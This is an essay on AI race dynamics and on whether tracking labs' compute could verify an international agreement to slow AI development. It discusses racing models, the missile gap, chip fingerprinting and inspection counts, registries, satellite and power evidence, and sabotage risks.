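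A firm may be tempted to cheat by racing in secret. If rivals see its progress only after a lag L, it will have built a lead of (1 − g) × L before they react, where g is the rivals' pace as a fraction of full speed. With g = 0.5 and a lag of eight months, that lead equals four months of full-speed progress, and a rival that starts racing after it finds out won't necessarily close the gap.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the risk is low, the firms won't hold back however fast they see each other's progress. If the risk is high enough, they can hold back however long the lag before they see it. At risk levels in between, restraint can last only if the lag is below some limit. Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate that limit in months, so we can't use the model to judge whether real labs learn about each other fast enough.

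Faster information isn't always better, though. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies firms that cannot restart development once they stop, where each suspects the other might never stop. When news travels fast, each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop, and if both do this, neither stops. Slower news makes waiting more dangerous, so a firm may prefer to stop without confirming that the other has.

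In one of their numerical examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. Both firms stopping at once is a stable outcome if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, or less than about 0.6, but not in between. An improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse if it was too small. If firms have no doubts about each other, faster detection only helps.

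### The missile gap

The "missile gap" is the classic case of a country building weapons because it overestimated its rival. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Khrushchev hoped the Americans would think they were too far behind to compete, but they built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

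Better observation did a lot to correct the mistake. American spy satellites first returned photographs in August 1960, and intelligence estimates fell steeply the next year.

But the correction didn't stop the buildup. The United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, and it added about 96% of them after learning it was ahead. Some were probably already on order, and the government had other reasons to want them. So although the case is good evidence that exaggerated estimates can start a buildup, it is much weaker evidence that accurate estimates can end one.

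Accurate information can also speed up a race. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and anyone with a radio could verify the achievement. The US government, which had given its own satellite program a low priority, put a satellite into orbit less than four months later.

The comparison between the missile gap and the AI race fails for two reasons. The missile estimates were dozens of times too high, while public estimates of the leading labs' compute are usually within a factor of about two. An error as large as the missile one would be hard to sustain when chip suppliers publish their revenue. Missiles also earned no money, so fear of a rival was a large part of the reason to build them. A lab with customers on a waiting list would buy more AI chips even if it had no competitors, because the chips bring in revenue.

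The most important difference is that counting missiles comes close to measuring the threat, because a missile is a finished weapon, while counting chips does not. A chip might be used to train a dangerous model or to choose advertisements, and you can't tell which from a photograph of the building.

### What do errors and delays do to these results?

Wrong estimates can be dangerous whether they are too high or too low. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, consider the case where e = 0.8 and the true lead is 0.4. If both teams know the lead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. The follower chooses (1 − e) times the leader's level, or 0.1.

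Suppose both teams trust an estimate that puts the lead at only 0.2. The leader lowers its safety to 0.25 and still wins, so the chance of disaster rises to 75%. If the estimate is 0.6 instead, the leader raises its safety to 0.75 and the follower chooses 0.15. The follower is closer than either team thinks, so it unexpectedly wins, and the chance of disaster is 85%. In this example, overestimating the lead is more dangerous than underestimating it.

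Labs that know the estimates are rough would behave differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents uncertainty about the technology with a number, σ. A competitor whose lead equals σ has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose lead is a tenth of σ has only a 52% chance. When labs are close, a lead in compute seems to give odds near the lower figure, since Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in 2026 despite having had less compute. In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race judged by compute would have low decisiveness, and public information makes such races safer.

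One weakness of that argument is that labs also know how good their own unreleased models are, and some learn about their rivals' models through rumors. A lab could combine a compute estimate with that knowledge and learn much more from it than an outsider could.

Public estimates are also too imprecise to show that a race is close, which is the most dangerous thing they could reveal. For example, they can't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025. They can much more reliably show that a lab is far behind, and in most of these models, learning that the gap is wide lowers the risk.

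Rivals learn about some changes in a lab's compute later than others. Epoch AI published its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026, by which time a lab whose compute was growing fourfold a year would have had 2.8 times as much. Construction is often visible a year before a site opens, so rivals get early warning of a big expansion. They get no such warning when a lab moves chips it already has from serving users to training. The secret sprint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* could be such a move, so counting chips would do little to discourage it.

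### Should anyone publish compute estimates?

Compute trackers could feed the race by replacing labs' vague sense of competition with a ranking. A lab near the bottom may have to explain its position to investors and recruits, and buying chips is an easy way to improve it. OpenAI was already judging its own needs by Google's GPU count in 2017. Estimates of national compute could also raise the risk of conflict between countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a leading country that wants to show it wouldn't use a decisive advantage to dominate its rival, because a rival that doubted this might attack first. A public chart of a growing lead could make the rival harder to reassure.

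Even if trackers led labs to buy more chips, the effect on safety would be uncertain. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. It can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, depending on the size of the market, because firms can spend the extra resources on safety as well as speed.

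On the other hand, trackers make it harder for labs to exaggerate. Satellite images contradicted Elon Musk's early claim of a gigawatt at Colossus 2. A rival that believed the claim would have thought it was further behind than it was, as the US Air Force did in 1957. Trackers can also tell the public what companies would rather keep quiet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, making it harder for the public to debate the risks.

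Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a similar lesson from *Racing to Ruin* in *Import AI 468*. He writes that any hope of slowing AI development depends on ways for companies to share information openly. He means information from the companies themselves, which could be far more detailed than an outside estimate of their chips.

The case for publishing compute estimates seems stronger, mainly because the leading labs already have other sources, such as shared suppliers and former employees. They would probably learn little new from a free public estimate, while governments, journalists and smaller developers would learn a great deal. The estimates should include error ranges, since the models suggest that false confidence in a lead can be worse than having no estimate.

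The same argument doesn't extend to details such as the date and size of a lab's next training run, from which rivals would learn much more about how close the race is. In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel for some warnings makes each public warning less likely to provoke a rival. Labs could similarly give the details of their training runs to a government or an outside evaluator, while the public has only estimates of their total compute.

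## Could compute tracking be used to check an agreement to slow AI development?

Public compute estimates could expose a large violation of an agreement to slow AI development, such as a lab having nearly twice the compute it was allowed, but not a lab training a forbidden model on permitted chips. Detecting that would take inspections, information from people inside the company, or records from the chips, and much of the technology needed is still at the prototype stage.

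### What would inspectors have to check?

An agreement that limited training would need three checks: that nobody has a large hidden data center, that declared chips are where their owners say they are, and that nobody uses those chips for training beyond the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem similarly. It proposes monitoring only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so universities and small companies would not be monitored.

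Current counting methods are poor at finding hidden sites. Companies had sold roughly 42 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by late 2026, so a 10% error in that total would be 4.2 million H100e, more than twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Satellite images work best when analysts already know where to look. FAS considers them poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch because the buildings can look too generic.

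The methods work better at declared sites, where estimates of power are usually within a factor of 1.4, but they reveal almost nothing about what the chips are doing.

### Catching one chip

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and detailed way to check what chips are doing. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The proposal has three parts:

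- **On the chip:** At random moments, built-in software records a fingerprint of the model weights (the learned numbers) in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the weights change but doesn't reveal them.
- **At the data center:** The lab keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. For every fingerprint, it must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Inspectors test the transcript without repeating the whole run, which would cost as much as the original.
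- **In the supply chain:** Governments track chips from the factory, so inspectors have a full list to sample from.

Inspectors would then examine randomly chosen chips for fingerprints and signs of tampering. They need to catch only one chip from a forbidden run. If the run used 1% of all chips, checking 230 would give them a 90% chance:

1 − 0.99^230 ≈ 90%

Shavit calculated that detecting a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP among 10 million H100s would take about 6,000 chip inspections a year. For 42 million H100 equivalents and a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the number rises to about 32,000. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumed, this would take 32 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

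That number is encouraging, but the 90% chance applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a fingerprint from before a run crosses the limit can't show that the run broke it. The calculation also assumes that every chip keeps these records. Shavit pointed out that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find them. A country with enough untracked chips could do the whole run on those. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips, which could do 10^26 FLOP in about four to nine days if someone could gather them in one place.

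### What each method can detect

| Method | Hidden chips | Chips at a declared site | Forbidden training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales figures | Only a huge diversion | No | No |
| Chip registry and location checks | Chips missing from their registered place | Yes, if the chips support it | No |
| Satellite images | Some large construction | Rough power capacity | No |
| Power records | Large unexplained loads | A limit on how many can run | Hints at most |
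| Physical inspections | Only at sites inspectors can enter | Yes | Partly |
| Training records checked against chip logs | No | Only for chips with logs | Yes, if the technology works |

A **chip registry** would replace estimates of sales with a list of serial numbers and owners. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a proposal that chip producers and sellers report every transfer, including those to cloud companies. To test whether a chip had moved, a server at a known location could send it a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away, since the signal has to travel both ways. That could show that a chip had not been moved from Malaysia to Beijing, but not which building it was in. A chip that never replies might be broken,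 switched off or smuggled, and someone would have to check in person.

**Images** have already revealed one company exceeding a limit. In April 2025, photographs from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where, according to FAS, the company had permission for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after complaints. Photographs can't show a training run, though, because it happens indoors. Heat images might help a little. A satellite launched in March 2026 can take them with 3.5-meter pixels, which might show whether a finished building is running.

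Power records are more precise than images. Estimates of Colossus's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the local utility had published a figure of 300. Baker and colleagues also suggest putting sensors inside the data center. Inspectors would estimate how much calculation the chips had done from their power use and compare it with the work the lab had declared. If the declared work accounted for only 80% of the calculation, they would ask about the rest. But in training, the same chips typically do useful work at anywhere from 15% to 35% of their peak speed, so a lab could hide a forbidden run by claiming that its permitted work was inefficient.

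### How big a violation could outsiders see?

Suppose an agreement limits a lab to 1 million H100e, and outsiders know its compute to within 30% either way. To be confident of a violation, they need the low end of their range to be above the limit. Their central estimate must therefore be at least:

1 million ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 million

But they may also have underestimated the lab, whose true compute could be 30% higher than their estimate:

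1.43 million × 1.3 ≈ 1.86 million

The lab would have to exceed the limit by about 86%, or 860,000 H100e, before outsiders could reliably detect it. They would have roughly even odds of catching a lab that was 43% over. An extra 860,000 H100e is a lot to miss, since it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two to five days.

Epoch AI's intervals for the end of 2025 imply that, to be detectable, a violation would have to be about 75% for OpenAI and 150% for Google DeepMind, but only 27% for SpaceXAI, because SpaceX disclosed its chip counts.

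A freeze would be easier to check than a fixed limit. Outsiders who confuse IT power with facility power, for example, probably make the same mistake in both years, so it mostly cancels out when they calculate growth. New buildings are also hard to miss at a known site. A lab that ignored the freeze and kept growing fourfold a year would be 86% above the frozen level in about five months.

A limit on the size of training runs would be much harder to check from outside. A 30% error in the estimate of OpenAI's 2025 total would be about 520,000 H100e, roughly twice the 253,000 or so that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. Even with a perfect count, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI used the chips for training or to answer customers' questions.

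### Going inside

Access to a lab's own records would make the error much smaller. If inspectors could count its chips to within 2%, they could reliably detect a violation of about 4% (by the same calculation, 1.02 ÷ 0.98). Job records would also show how many chips the lab used for each model and for how long. A version of this has already happened, when METR's staff saw internal data on training compute at Anthropic.

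Such access depends on the company's honesty. An evaluator can't find a data center that is missing from the records, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence before the public saw it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six separate layers of checks: security features on chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, power and other sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Hiding a run on 100,000 chips would require many employees to keep quiet, although a government could make the run easier to hide by punishing whistleblowers.

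The devices are further off. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. The system records network traffic and repeats some of the declared calculations to check whether the results match. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish any failures. These are sensible experiments, but a leading training run uses thousands of racks.

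### Who wants to slow down, and what would they count?

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request is for the ability to slow down later and doesn't mention a limit on compute. Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the underlying problem is that each lab thinks it would lose too much by slowing down alone.

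The Institute for Progress, a think tank, described a more specific version of the idea, in which labs would have incentives to move compute from automated research to serving users or to safety work if that research crossed a danger threshold. A lab could do this without giving up any chips, so counting its chips would not show whether it had complied. The institute therefore wants the government and industry to develop verification technology and build a fully verifiable data center. It also wants US intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor compute without other countries' cooperation.

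Dario Amodei's proposals rely more on people than on chip counts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he called giving evaluators employee-like access the key step for making any commitment verifiable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds proposals for risk assessments, testing and audits, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

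Outsiders who track compute could hardly check either promise. The same chips would still be running during those 14 days, perhaps even running the same model, and only someone who could see the research jobs could tell that anything had changed.

Compute matters more in Amodei's plans for China. He wants safety talks while the United States keeps its chip export controls. In December he said he would support a pause only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026). He also doubted that such a halt would last, and preferred measures such as chip controls (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, 2026).

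Häggström (2026) criticizes the plan in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finding 14 days hopelessly short. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). In September, Sacks had told the labs to slow down by themselves and said that product liability should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Compute tracking has almost no role in that approach, because liability applies after a product has caused harm.

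The charge of regulatory capture deserves an answer, because Karpf (2026), who is no ally of the industry, also objects to letting it regulate itself and notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is ahead. How a compute rule affects competition depends on its design. A freeze on everyone's compute would protect the labs that already have the most, while a common ceiling would restrict the largest labs first. Independent inspectors would also make it harder for a lab to write rules that bind only its rivals.

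The fear of falling behind China is harder to answer. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) argued that compute will probably decide the competition and that the United States has a large advantage in it. On that view, a mutual limit would give up the main American advantage. Anthropic itself has called for tighter controls on compute reaching Chinese labs. China would have to declare chips it may have acquired illegally, and would have little reason to accept a freeze that left it with about 14% of the world's compute.

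Shavit suggested that the United States might relax some restrictions if China could prove it used American chips only for agreed purposes. This trade seems more promising than asking China to accept inspections with nothing in return, though each government would have to trust equipment that the other could try to sabotage.

### Would a limit on compute still work in a few years?

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 3.5 to 6 a year, according to estimates so far. Next year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would therefore allow a model that takes 3.5 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the limit would have to fall by the same factor each year, and smaller training runs are harder to detect. If the world's compute also grew 2.6-fold, the 32,000 yearly inspections would become roughly 290,000 to 500,000 after one year.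 That would still take only 290 to 500 inspectors, but the number could not keep growing at that rate for long.

One reply is that a slowdown would reduce the experiments that produce better methods. Another comes from Epoch AI's critique of training compute, which still predicts that the most advanced abilities will appear first in the models that use the most compute. If so, inspectors can use compute to choose which models to examine, even if they can't use it to measure how dangerous those models are. This works better for delaying frontier development than for permanently banning an ability.

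Labs could also spread one training run over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers exempting data centers that are too small for a large run, but points out that progress in distributed training could make small clusters useful together. A hundred sites with 2,500 H100e each would match the chips used for GPT-6 Astra, though slow connections between them would waste some of that capacity. Registering chips wherever they are would close much of this loophole. Inspectors could also treat sites that exchange a lot of data as a single site.

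Training and inference are nearly impossible to tell apart from outside, but a model's weights change during training and stay the same while it answers users. Fingerprints of the weights taken at random times could therefore reveal which was happening. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because many of its chips spend their time generating answers. Those chips still need updated weights as the model learns, so their fingerprints should change from time to time. A lab might claim that the changes came from switching between finished models, and inspectors would need its transcripts to rule that out.

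### Could monitoring help someone choose targets?

The same information could help a state attack its rival's data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would sabotage a rival that seemed about to gain dominance through AI, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centers. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this view, the threat of sabotage could discourage states from trying to gain dominance, much as an agreement would, and each state needs to see what the other is building.

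Outside observation is a dangerous basis for such a threat. It shows a new site long before anyone trains a model there, and it can't distinguish a forbidden training run from heavy customer use. A nervous government might attack a harmless site, or strike as soon as a building opened because it didn't expect another warning. Good inspections would reduce that danger by letting a state prove that it was complying.

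Inspections also create new risks. Inspectors might learn how a site's network and security work, which would help a saboteur far more than learning its location, since anyone can already buy pictures of the largest sites and their substations. A state that feared this might bury its data centers or scatter its chips, and its rival could easily mistake those precautions for cheating. Shavit's proposal would partly solve this by letting the owner remove a server's storage and send the selected chips to a neutral place, so that foreign inspectors never enter the data center.
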